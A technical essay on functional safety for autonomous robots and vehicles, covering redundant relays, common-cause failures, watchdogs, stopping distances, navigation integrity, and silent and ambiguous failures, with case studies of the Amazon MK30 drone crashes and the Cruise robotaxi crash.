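A monthly manual test could replace the docking check. It gives 0.00037, slightly better than the docking check with a yearly test, but a fleet of 100 robots would need 1,200 manual tests a year. Hauke and colleagues accept reliance on manual action only in exceptional cases, because people often fail to do what is necessary, whether from idleness, work pressure or poor information.

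The formula also assumes a perfect yearly test. Lundteigen notes that real tests may miss some hidden failures, for instance because the test conditions are milder than real use. If the technician's test misses a tenth of the failures that the docking check misses, and the relay stays in service for ten years, those failures contribute $10^{-8} \times 87{,}600 / 2$, or another 0.00044. This brings the total to 0.00083, almost twice the original figure.

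How often people need the stop also matters. Standards use PFD for safety functions needed at most once a year, and the hourly rate of dangerous failures for those needed more often. Both scales lead to safety integrity levels (SIL), where a higher number means a more reliable function. In Lundteigen's table of the levels, a PFD of 0.00044 falls in the range for SIL 3, while an hourly rate of $10^{-7}$ falls in the range for SIL 2. The same relay can therefore fit a higher level in a hospital where staff seldom press the button. (A real rating covers the whole function from button to motors, and also depends on its design.)

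### When the check fails

The docking check depends on a circuit that measures the voltage at the motors. If this circuit sticks at zero, every check passes, even when the relay's contacts are welded. The broken circuit doesn't affect driving, so nobody notices that it has reduced the robot's coverage from the documented 90% to zero.

A simple remedy is to read the voltage twice, first with the relay closed and then with it open. A circuit stuck at zero fails the first reading. The robot should also stay in the dock if the two readings are the same.

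ISO 13849-1 sets only modest requirements for test equipment, because someone can be harmed only if the equipment fails first, the part it monitors fails next, and someone then needs that part. For a system with a single channel (one path from sensor to motor), Hauke and colleagues limit the test equipment's dangerous failure rate to twice that of the channel it tests.

Such a system must also test itself often enough. DGUV gives a minimum of 100 tests for each time the safety function is needed. Hauke and colleagues report that with only 25 tests, the probability of failure rises by at most about 10%. If staff press the emergency stop once a week, the robot needs a test every 100 minutes or so. A robot that docks every 20 minutes and tests itself each time easily exceeds this. A bumper that touches something ten times a day would need 1,000 tests a day, too many to run only at the dock.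 The system can instead test the bumper each time it is needed, provided the test is fast enough to prevent the harm.

Detection must also lead to a safe state. If the contacts weld while the robot is driving, switching off the coil will not open them. Hauke and colleagues explain that such a system needs a second way to shut the machine down. On the delivery robot, this could be an input on the motor controller that disables its output.

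### Two relays with one weakness

Designers often add a second relay in series with the first, so that either can cut the power. If the two fail independently, each with an undetected rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour and a yearly test, the average chance that both are dead is

$$\frac{(\lambda_{DU}\,\tau)^2}{3} = \frac{(10^{-7} \times 8{,}760)^2}{3} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-7}.$$

This is 1,700 times better than one relay only if the two relays fail independently. They may not, because both may come from the same faulty batch or sit beside the same hot motor, and one program may control both coils. If that program hangs with both outputs on, neither relay opens. Microchip notes that simple redundancy cannot prevent design errors from causing failure, because both copies behave wrongly in the same way. A shared power supply matters less here because both relays open when they lose current, but its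 failure could disable two monitors at once.

Engineers represent such common-cause failures with a beta factor, $\beta$, the fraction of a part's failures that take out its twin too. They treat this fraction as a single unprotected part:

$$PFD \approx \frac{\beta\,\lambda_{DU}\,\tau}{2} + \frac{\big((1-\beta)\,\lambda_{DU}\,\tau\big)^2}{3}$$

| Arrangement | Average chance that the power stays on |
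|---|---|
| One relay | 0.00044 |
| Two relays, fully independent | 0.00000026 |
| Two relays, $\beta$ = 5% | 0.000022 |
| Two relays, $\beta$ = 15% | 0.000066 |

With a beta factor of 5%, the value that Lundteigen quotes for relays from a 2009 draft handbook, the second relay reduces the risk by a factor of 20. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the first term, so using two different relays helps more than making each one a little more reliable. At 10%, the second relay still reduces the risk tenfold, though a designer who assumed that the relays fail independently would have expected a far larger reduction. Hauke and colleagues' claim that a beta factor of 10% or more almost completely wipes out the benefits of redundancy is therefore too strong for these relays.

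The evidence suggests engineers have used beta factors that are too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed beta factors of 11% to 20% for the main equipment groups, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 handbook. Of the 44 dangerous fire damper failures that automatic checks had not detected, 23 belonged to common-cause events. The rates varied widely, and some installations had no common-cause events in certain equipment groups. The exact numbers may not apply to a hospital robot, which does not face the salt and corrosion that offshore valves do.

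ISO 13849-1 addresses the problem with a checklist. Designers earn points for measures such as separate cabling (15 points) and different technologies or physical principles (20 points), and need 65 out of 100. The standard's simplified method assumes that a design with 65 points has a beta factor of 2%. The oil and gas findings are a reason to treat that figure as optimistic until robot makers have collected their own data.

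For the delivery robot, diversity might mean pairing the relay with an electronic switch and giving each its own controller and clock. A speed monitor needs its own sensor for the same reason.

### How much time there is

A check earns its coverage only if the machine reaches a safe state in time. ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. The safety mechanisms must detect the fault and bring the vehicle to a safe state within it:

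$$t_{detect} + t_{react} < t_{tolerant}$$

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) points out that when a function is spread over many components, each uses up part of this time. Moving the function to one central computer can shorten the chain of components, but the computer then becomes a single point of failure.

The end of the interval is harder to determine than its start. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can definitively record when a fault occurs, but current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

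For a moving robot, distance is often easier to judge. Let $t_{react}$ now mean only the delay between detection and the start of braking. The robot keeps its speed $v$ until then and covers $v(t_{detect} + t_{react})$. If it then slows at a constant rate $a$, it takes a time $v/a$ to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, and covers another $v^2/2a$. The total distance is

$$d = v\,(t_{detect} + t_{react}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

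Suppose the lidar fails while the robot drives at 0.9 m/s towards a trolley one metre ahead. The computer detects the failure after three missing scans (0.3 seconds), the relay and brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond, and the robot then slows at 1 m/s². It travels 0.27 metres before detection, 0.09 metres before the brakes act and 0.41 metres while braking. It stops after 0.77 metres, 0.23 metres short of the trolley. If detection took longer than about 0.56 seconds, the robot would hit the trolley.

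This design would fail a comparison of times, since the robot would hit the trolley after 1.1 seconds at constant speed but needs 1.3 seconds to stop. The design is still adequate because the robot covers less ground each second as it brakes, so the time rule is conservative in this case.

Speed has a large effect on stopping distance. At 2.0 m/s, the speed of the delivery robot in the Chinese hospital study, the same delays and braking give 2.8 metres. The loose encoder cable increases the real stopping distance to 0.9 metres, because the robot travels at 1.0 m/s while its software calculates with 0.9. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, they cover 1.56 metres during the 1.3 seconds the robot needs to stop, so the robot must begin its response while they are at least 2.3 metres apart.

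The calculation assumes that a stationary robot is safe, which is true of a wheeled, cabinet-shaped robot on a level floor, but a walking robot falls over if a relay cuts its power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They built a stop system for a humanoid from industrial safety components with known failure rates, but a safe stop also depended on the robot's own balancing software, for which they could give no failure rate.

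### Watchdogs and timeouts

A watchdog can detect a hung program. It is a counter that the main program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors. The watchdog should have its own clock, because one that shares the computer's clock stops when that clock stops.

A basic watchdog detects only that resets have stopped, so it misses a program stuck in a loop that includes the reset. Some designs therefore reject resets that come too early as well as too late. The Watchdog Manager in AUTOSAR, a common software framework for cars, also checks that a program runs its steps in a permitted order. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024) notes, however, that the Watchdog Manager's specification does not include a full map of the permitted paths.

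A heartbeat does the same job over a network. The remote operator's station might send the robot a numbered message every 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops if too many fail to arrive. The messages are numbered because a network can also repeat, reorder or delay them. Hauke and colleagues list other defences, including time stamps and checks on the data. Under the European Machinery Directive, a machine under wireless control must stop automatically when it does not receive the correct control signal. A new regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027.

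A longer timeout causes fewer needless stops but lets the robot travel further after the link fails. If the radio loses 1% of messages at random and the robot stops after two missing in a row, it will make about 3.6 needless stops per hour. If it waits for five, random losses will stop it about once in 30 years of driving. The longer wait adds 0.3 seconds, or 27 centimetres of travel. In practice, radio losses come in bursts, as when the robot enters a lift, and no timeout short enough to be useful will outlast a burst of 20 seconds. It may be better to let the robot stand still in the lift and resume when the link returns.

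Thresholds on residuals involve the same trade-off. Suppose the gap between encoder and lidar distances scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the monitor checks it ten times a second. With the loose cable, the gap grows by 10 centimetres per second.

| Rule for an alarm | Time to detect the loose cable | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 6 cm | 0.6 s | 97 per hour |
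| One reading beyond 10 cm | 1.0 s | one in 2 days of driving |
| Three readings in a row beyond 6 cm | 0.8 s | one in 2 months of driving |

These figures assume that the scatter follows a bell curve and that each reading is independent of the last. Under those assumptions, requiring three readings in a row beats raising the threshold on both counts. A wheel that slips for half a second disturbs five consecutive readings, so they are no longer independent, and the three-reading rule loses much of its advantage. Designers should therefore measure false alarms on real floors. A needless stop interrupts the robot's work even when nobody has to respond to it.

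### What satellite navigation specifies

Aviation has the fullest specification of this kind. A pilot who relies on satellite navigation needs a prompt warning when the reported position is no longer trustworthy. Engineers call this property integrity and specify it numerically. The alert limit is the largest position error that is safe for the current operation. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and the warning. The integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error passes the limit and no warning arrives in time.

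These three are requirements. The fourth quantity, the protection level, is a bound on position error that the receiver calculates during flight from the satellite geometry and expected signal errors. The probability that the true error exceeds this bound should be no greater than the integrity risk allows. The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, the receiver warns the pilot not to use the system, even if the position is accurate.

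The International Civil Aviation Organization sets stricter values as an aircraft gets closer to the ground.

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise over land | 3.7 km | none | 5 minutes | $10^{-7}$ per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 10 seconds | $10^{-7}$ per hour |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach |

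(On a Category I approach, the pilot must normally see the runway or its lights by about 60 metres above the ground.)

Satellite navigation receivers find faulty satellites by comparing residuals, the differences between the measured distances to the satellites and the distances implied by the computed position. A position fix has four unknowns, three coordinates and the receiver's clock error, so it needs four satellites. A fifth lets the receiver detect that one signal is wrong, and a sixth lets it identify and exclude that signal. Networks of ground stations, such as Europe's EGNOS, also monitor the satellites and broadcast warnings.

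The delivery robot cannot receive these signals reliably indoors, but the method suits it well. Suppose it must stop within half a metre of the laboratory door, so the alert limit is half a metre. In the long plain corridor, it has only its encoders, which the designers assume drift by at most 2% of the distance travelled. The protection level reaches half a metre after 25 metres, and the robot should slow down and ask for help, even though no check has found a fault.

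This version doesn't account for faults such as the loose cable. After 20 metres, the robot calculates a bound of about 0.4 metres, but its true error is 2 metres. It gives no warning because the 2% figure describes healthy encoders. For each fault that the monitors might miss, aviation engineers estimate how likely it is and how large an error it could cause before detection, and they enlarge the bound accordingly.

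Road vehicles need much tighter limits than aircraft. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) derives limits for passenger cars from vehicle dimensions and road geometry. On motorways, the error in a car's estimated sideways position must stay within 0.57 metres. On local streets, the limit is 0.29 metres both sideways and along the road. Buildings there block some satellites and reflect the signals of others, and several signals can be wrong at once, which defeats a method designed to exclude one bad satellite. Developers therefore add cameras, lidar and maps, but the protection level then needs a trustworthy bound on the errors from these sources too. Decades of measurements support such bounds for satellite signals in open sky, but no comparable record exists for a camera that confuses two similar junctions. A car's protection level can therefore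 look as rigorous as an aircraft's while being based on much weaker data.

### Failures that have no failure rate

Like proofs of diagnosability, coverage figures account only for the failures on the list. If the relay's FMEDA had omitted an undetectable failure with a rate of 200 per billion hours, the true coverage would be 900 out of 1,200, or 75%. No calculation within the FMEDA would reveal the omission. Careful reviews and records of failures in service can reduce this problem for hardware, since relays of the same type fail in similar ways.

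The larger gap is functional insufficiencies, such as a detector that misses a person lying on the floor. ISO 26262 doesn't cover them, and they have no useful failure rate per hour. The detector may miss such a person every time, so the risk depends on how often people lie in corridors. A robot that detects 99% of its hardware failures can therefore still run into someone its detector misses.

Standards for AI components do not yet give an equivalent figure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how engineers compare calculated hardware failure rates with limits for each safety level, but says that ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, calls for the same methods at every level. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI, according to DGUV.

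Under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for functional insufficiencies, engineers instead look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. For a known hazardous scenario, they change the design or restrict where the vehicle may go, then test the result. To find unknown ones, they drive long distances, run varied simulations and keep monitoring vehicles in service. The aim is to make the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios acceptably small. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for judging that risk.

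This fills the gap in scope, but the evidence is much harder to collect. If a fleet runs for $T$ hours without a hazardous event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about $3/T$. To support a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, the figure for the relay's undetected failures, the fleet needs 30 million hours without an event. A hundred delivery robots driving 16 hours a day would take 51 years, and their software and surroundings would have to stay the same throughout. Developers must therefore rely partly on simulations and on tests of scenarios they chose themselves, and that list of scenarios is again incomplete. Hours in service count as evidence only if somebody would have noticed a hazardous event.

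## Silent failures

A failure is silent for an observer when the system stops doing what it should but keeps producing output, and no error signal or alarm reaches that observer. For example, if a delivery robot with a loose encoder cable rolls past the laboratory where it should stop, a nurse nearby can easily see the failure, but it is silent for a remote operator who receives no alarm.

A silent failure can still be diagnosable. The sensor data may contain plenty of evidence of it, but the designers never built a check that uses that evidence. The remedy is then new software, whereas a failure that leaves no trace in the data requires a new sensor or a deliberate test.

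Silent failures arise in at least six ways, and a check that exposes one kind often misses the others.

### Frozen and stale data

Suppose the delivery robot's camera freezes, and its electronics keep sending the last good frame thirty times a second. Every copy is a sharp picture of an empty corridor. A timer that detects missing frames never goes off, because frames keep arriving. A checksum, a number calculated from the data to reveal transmission errors, also passes, because the image reaches the computer unaltered.

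The usual check for a frozen camera feed is a counter that the camera writes into each frame. It misses a freeze that happens before the counter is added, for example when the image memory stops updating but the circuit that numbers the frames still runs. Comparing each image with the previous one catches this, because electronic noise means two real frames are almost never identical, even in an empty corridor.

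Checking that video frames are new and correctly numbered does not reveal a delay. A stream that runs half a second late passes both checks, but if the robot is moving at 0.9 m/s, each frame shows the corridor from 45 centimetres further back. To make the delay detectable, the camera has to record when it captured each frame, using a clock synchronized with the computer's. If the computer timestamps the frames on arrival instead, they all look current.

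Engineers have trouble testing checks for camera faults because most real cameras cannot freeze on command. *How GM "breaks" camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles* (Rai, 2026) describes a programmable device that imitates a camera. It sends a valid video stream and inserts frozen frames, checksum errors or missing lines at an exact frame number. This confirms only that a diagnostic works for the faults engineers have programmed.

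### Plausible wrong values

A range check rejects impossible readings, such as a robot speed of 50 m/s, but it accepts an encoder reading of 0.9 m/s when the true speed is 1.0 m/s. To catch an error like that, a monitor needs a second sensor that works on a different principle, or a physical limit on how fast the quantity can change.

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Oregon on 16 December 2024. The first had dropped its package at a dummy house and flown back to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut the power to its six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). According to documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, faulty lidar readings had led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors. Bloomberg's account of the documents appears in Claims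 Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). A software update had made the lidar more likely to give false readings in rain.

The rain is disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's statement of probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update and does not mention the weather. The update is therefore much better established as a cause than the rain.

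A range check would have accepted the reading of zero, because zero is a normal altitude for a drone and stopping the motors is the normal response. A limit on the rate of change might have caught the error. Even in free fall, a drone needs 3.7 seconds to drop 66 metres, so software could reject any reading that fell from 66 metres to zero faster than that. This limit would still accept a false reading that fell at the speed of an ordinary descent.

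Amazon's previous model, the MK27, detected landings with a lidar and two squat switches, which are metal prongs that push in when the drone touches the ground. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no squat switches, and three people familiar with the crashes said that such a backup might have prevented them.

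An Amazon spokesperson called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and the company now used multiple sensor inputs so that one incorrect lidar reading could not cause an accident.

Under the old majority rule, two working switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading, which is a strong argument for having them. Amazon is right that this doesn't prove what a different aircraft would have done. A switch can also jam in the pushed-in position, and a false lidar reading would then give the wrong result a majority. But Amazon says its fix was to stop relying on a single reading, and the switches had served the same purpose. A second lidar running the same update might not have helped,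 since two drones failed within four minutes of each other.

### Corrupted computation

Every check so far assumes that the processor calculates correctly, but some processors don't. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's experience with chips that have manufacturing defects. In a silent data corruption, a program finishes normally and reports no error, but its output differs from that of an error-free run.

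About 1,000 per million of Google's chips cause such corruption, and the rate ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms. Mitra and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because the tests are not thorough enough to find every bad chip. Processors already known to be bad produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 51 days. If each robot in a fleet of 100 had one processor from the same population, the chance that at least one robot had a corrupting chip would be about 10%.

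Stricter defect targets don't guarantee that robot makers will get better chips. Manufacturers aim for close to zero defective parts per million in cars, compared with 100 in commercial products, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer engineers. But Mitra and colleagues found that data-centre chips had defect rates at least ten times their target.

A chip's own health signals are little help in detecting silent data corruption (SDC). *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) that the Chinese technology company ByteDance had used to train language models. Their memory-error counts, temperatures, clock frequencies and status registers all looked the same as those of healthy devices. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many errors appear only with particular operations and input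 values. Testing at delivery is not enough either, since only 25% of the corruption cases were found before deployment and 40% appeared around a year afterwards.

The remaining option is to check the results, most simply by calculating everything twice. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds duplicate instructions to ordinary programs and compares the two outputs. A broken processor can give two different answers to the same calculation. In a simulated example, the researchers altered a processor design so that it always treated a certain input as ready, even when the value was still on its way from memory. The first multiplication used a zero in place of the missing value. By the time the duplicate ran, the value had arrived and the answer was correct.

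Vavelidou and colleagues ran the tool on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective. It identified 100 as defective, and its checks caught 39% more than the same programs' own checks on their final output. It misses defects that always produce the same wrong answer to the same calculation. They argue that manufacturers' tests are more likely to catch such defects before the chip is sold, since any program that uses the affected inputs will reveal them.

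Zheng and colleagues cover that gap by replaying the suspect calculation on a healthy GPU and looking for any difference. This is a good way to find a chip that needs replacing, but the result comes too late for a robot that is already moving. Detailed checking can also disturb what it measures. When they added heavy instrumentation to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing.

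Checks can run continuously without slowing the work much. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, describes a system that uses a lightweight test to find suspicious results and a definitive one to confirm them. Over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and slowed training by 0.86%. At that incident rate, 100 robots that each ran one such GPU for 16 hours a day would have an incident about once every three years. This estimate is rough because training puts a very heavy load on GPUs and the count includes only the incidents the system found.

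A wrong number inside a robot may do no harm. If a delivery robot miscalculates one lidar distance, the next scan replaces it a tenth of a second later, but a corrupted map stays wrong until someone reloads it. For this reason, *Silent Data Corruption in Robot Operating System* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a study of a widely used software framework for robots, uses drones to examine how corruption affects the whole mission instead of counting wrong calculations.

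### Controllers that compensate

A feedback controller adjusts its commands until the measured value matches the desired one, which can hide a fault. Suppose a wheel bearing on the delivery robot wears out and friction rises. The controller supplies more current to the motor, and the robot keeps driving at 0.9 m/s. A speed monitor detects nothing until the motor reaches its limit, perhaps when the robot is halfway up a ramp with a full load.

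The remedy is to monitor how hard the controller is working. If the motor normally draws 4 amps on a level floor and now draws 5.5, something has changed, though it might only be a heavy load of infusion bags. The monitor therefore also needs the robot's weight and the slope of the floor. Otherwise the designers must set the threshold high enough for the heaviest load, and the check will miss early wear.

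Motor current can reveal the bearing fault, but it would not reveal the loose encoder cable. Rolling friction barely depends on speed, so the current hardly changes once the robot has settled at its slightly higher speed. Detecting the cable fault requires an independent measurement of speed.

### Tasks recorded as complete

A delivery robot arrives at the laboratory, unlocks its drawer, waits a minute, locks the drawer and records the specimen as delivered. Nobody was at the desk, and the specimen is still in the drawer. Each command worked, so the log contains no errors. The false record closes the request, which removes the main reason for anyone to look for the specimen. If the specimen has a 25-minute deadline, it may be useless before a doctor asks where the result is.

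Software can avoid this by checking the outcome instead of the commands. A scale in the drawer would show that the specimen had not left, but it would not reveal that someone had taken the wrong package if both weighed the same. A barcode scan by the recipient would identify the wrong package, but it takes staff time on every delivery and cannot show that the specimen went from the desk to the analyser.

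### Confident misperception and the Cruise crash

In a confident misperception, the software misjudges the robot's surroundings and acts on the error without registering any uncertainty. The best-documented case is the crash of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a traffic light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a pedestrian then entered the crosswalk against the signal.

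| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at 9 km/h and accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h, in view of the robotaxi's camera. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her continuously. |
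| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Immediate braking would avoid contact. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h. The software classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins at perhaps 32 km/h because her body resists the car's movement. |
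| within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio. |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car gradually. |
| 8.8 | The car stops, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. |

The silent failure was that the software recorded the wrong kind of collision, although it registered the impact at once. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's response to a collision depended on factors such as where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The car stayed where it was after some collisions but pulled out of traffic after many others. Because the software classified this one as a side impact, the car began to pull out of traffic 0.05 seconds after stopping.

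A GM Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, partly because it failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The investigators found no hardware failure, and the software ran as written. While the car was dragging the pedestrian, its software flagged a failed wheel speed sensor, but the sensor was working. The wheels were turning at different speeds because one was spinning on her leg. Under ISO 21448, the wrong classification of the impact was a functional insufficiency. Cruise's recall still listed a defect in all 950 copies of the system, because it concerned a design that gave the wrong response, while the investigators were looking for a malfunction.

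### Signals the robotaxi did not use

The car's body blocked much of its lidar's view of the pedestrian around the moment of impact, which contributed to the wrong classification. But at least four other signals either indicated that a person was under the car or could have kept it from moving.

The software had tracked the pedestrian for most of the 38 seconds before the impact and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it. The car braked because the software detected an unidentified object that it presumed might be a person. Less than two seconds after the impact, the car drove off without accounting for that person. A rule for lost tracks would have helped. If the software loses track of someone within a few metres of the car, the car should not move until the software has established where they are. Such a rule would miss anyone the software never detected. It would also cause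 needless stops whenever someone stepped behind a parked van.

The feet and lower legs of the woman under the car were visible to the left side camera throughout the event. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. People under cars are presumably rare in training data, so improving the classifier would not be quick. A simpler check could compare the side view before and after a collision and hold the car still if anything new was sticking out from under it. That check would often fail at night or when someone was entirely beneath the car.

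The car's software treated the spinning wheel only as a loss of traction and a sensor fault. Its response probably limited her injuries, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres, but the slip took two seconds to trigger the degraded mode and the car took another three to stop. A car should stop immediately if a wheel spins just after a collision, because something caught under the car is then a more likely cause than the usual ones, such as a wet road.

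The last signal the car did not use was the judgement of its remote staff. They were connected within five seconds, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval before it moved. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a few more seconds, which is acceptable when a car has just hit something it presumes may be a person. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards a design that cleared the road quickly.

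Koopman's analysis is limited by its reliance on reports that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, and he recommends assuming that they show the company in the best possible light. Cruise's recall describes a pedestrian on the ground in the car's path, whereas Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. If Koopman is right, testing the repair with a dummy lying on the road would not reproduce the collision.

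Cruise says its updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show from driving alone that the rate had fallen below one in 10 million miles.

### What the absence of an alarm proves

A robot that has raised no alarm is more likely to be healthy than one about which nothing is known. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Let $p$ be the probability of a failure before anyone looks at the monitor, $c$ the chance that the monitor raises an alarm if there is a failure, and $\alpha$ the chance of a false alarm if there is none. Then

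$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose 1% of missions have a failure, the checks cover 60% of failures, and there are no false alarms. Out of 10,000 missions, 100 have a failure. The monitor raises an alarm in 60 of them, which leaves 40 failures among 9,940 quiet missions, or about 0.4%. The silence has reduced the probability by more than half. (A false alarm rate of 5% would change the result only slightly, to 0.42%.)

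If no check covers the failure, as with a detector that misses people lying on the floor, then $c$ is zero and all 100 failures remain among 10,000 quiet missions. The probability of a failure is still 1%, the same as before anyone looked at the monitor. False alarms don't change this if they are equally likely with and without the failure.

On the Google server platform that Mitra and colleagues describe, all methods together eventually found 3,857 defective machines per million. Tests before deployment had caught 479 of these, or 12%. Passing those tests therefore lowered a machine's chance of having one of these defects only from 0.39% to 0.34%, so a pass was very weak evidence that the machine was sound.

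How strongly a long run of checks without an alarm suggests that nothing is wrong depends on why the monitor misses failures. If each check has an independent 60% chance of catching the failure, ten checks without an alarm reduce a 1% probability of failure to about 0.0001%. But 60% coverage often means that the monitor always catches some kinds of failure and never catches others. In that case, the first check without an alarm reduces the probability to 0.4%, and further checks don't reduce it any more. Many of the defective GPUs at ByteDance would have passed the same stress test repeatedly, because the test never used the operations and values that triggered their errors.

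When a robot can fail in several ways, the absence of an alarm also changes how likely each failure is relative to the others. Suppose a mission has a 1% chance of a hardware failure, which monitors detect 99% of the time, and a separate 1% chance of a misperception, which they never detect. If no alarm is raised, the chance that the hardware failed drops to about 0.01%, while the chance of a misperception stays at about 1%. Better hardware checks would barely reduce the total chance of an undetected failure.

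To learn about the uncovered failure, someone has to create a situation that would reveal it. The hospital could lay a dummy on the floor of an empty corridor and send the robot towards it. A detector that misses at least half of all people lying down has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent trials. If a good detector always passes, five successes reduce the probability that the detector is this bad from 1% to about 0.03%. These figures hold only if the dummy resembles a real patient and the trials are independent, and five trials in the same corridor under the same lights are hardly independent.

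## Ambiguous failures

A failure is ambiguous to an observer when its visible signs fit two or more causes that call for different responses. An operator who receives an alarm may then know that something is wrong but not what to do about it. When the Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian, for instance, pulling out of traffic would have been appropriate after an ordinary side impact, but not with a person under the car.

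In an ambiguous failure, unlike a silent one, the observer gets a warning but cannot interpret it. A vague alarm message can create the same problem for an operator even when the robot's software has identified the cause. Uncertainty about severity does not make a failure ambiguous. A robot whose battery is draining too fast should return to its dock whether it has ten minutes left or twenty. Having many possible causes does not make a failure ambiguous either, if they all call for the same response. If the lidar stops sending scans, the robot should stop whether a cable or a motor has broken, though the failure is still ambiguous to the technician who has to order the spare part.

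### One sign, four causes

Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor with recognisable features, where it takes its position from the lidar. Its encoders report 0.9 m/s, but its estimated position has not changed for two seconds. At least four causes fit:

- The tyres are spinning on a wet floor.
- Someone's foot, or a blanket, is jammed under the cabinet where the bumper cannot touch it.
- The positioning software has hung and keeps repeating its last result while the robot drives on.
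- Interference in the encoder cable is producing false pulses while the wheels stand still. The motor controller reads the target speed and therefore sends almost no current.

Two further signals narrow the list.

| Cause | Is the robot moving? | Motor current | Raw lidar scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grip | no | low | unchanging |
| Trapped person or object | no | high, or low if the wheels are off the floor | unchanging |
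| Frozen position estimate | yes | normal | changing |
| Encoder fault | no | almost none | unchanging |

Changing scans point to a frozen estimate, and a motor that draws almost no current points to the encoder. The other two causes are harder to tell apart, because a foot wedged under the cabinet can lift the drive wheels slightly and let them spin as freely as they would on a wet floor. Antonante and colleagues state the limit formally: no method can always tell apart two faults that can produce the same test results.

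The robot still has to do something, and the three obvious actions have very different effects.

| Cause | Stop | Reverse | Push on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grip | robot blocks the corridor | may regain grip | wheels spin, and the robot may lurch when they grip |
| Trapped person or object | no more pushing, but the person may stay pinned | may free the person or drag them | worse injury |
| Frozen position estimate | robot stands still | robot backs up without tracking its position | robot drives on without tracking its position |
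| Encoder fault | no change | no movement | no movement, then a sudden start if the false pulses end |

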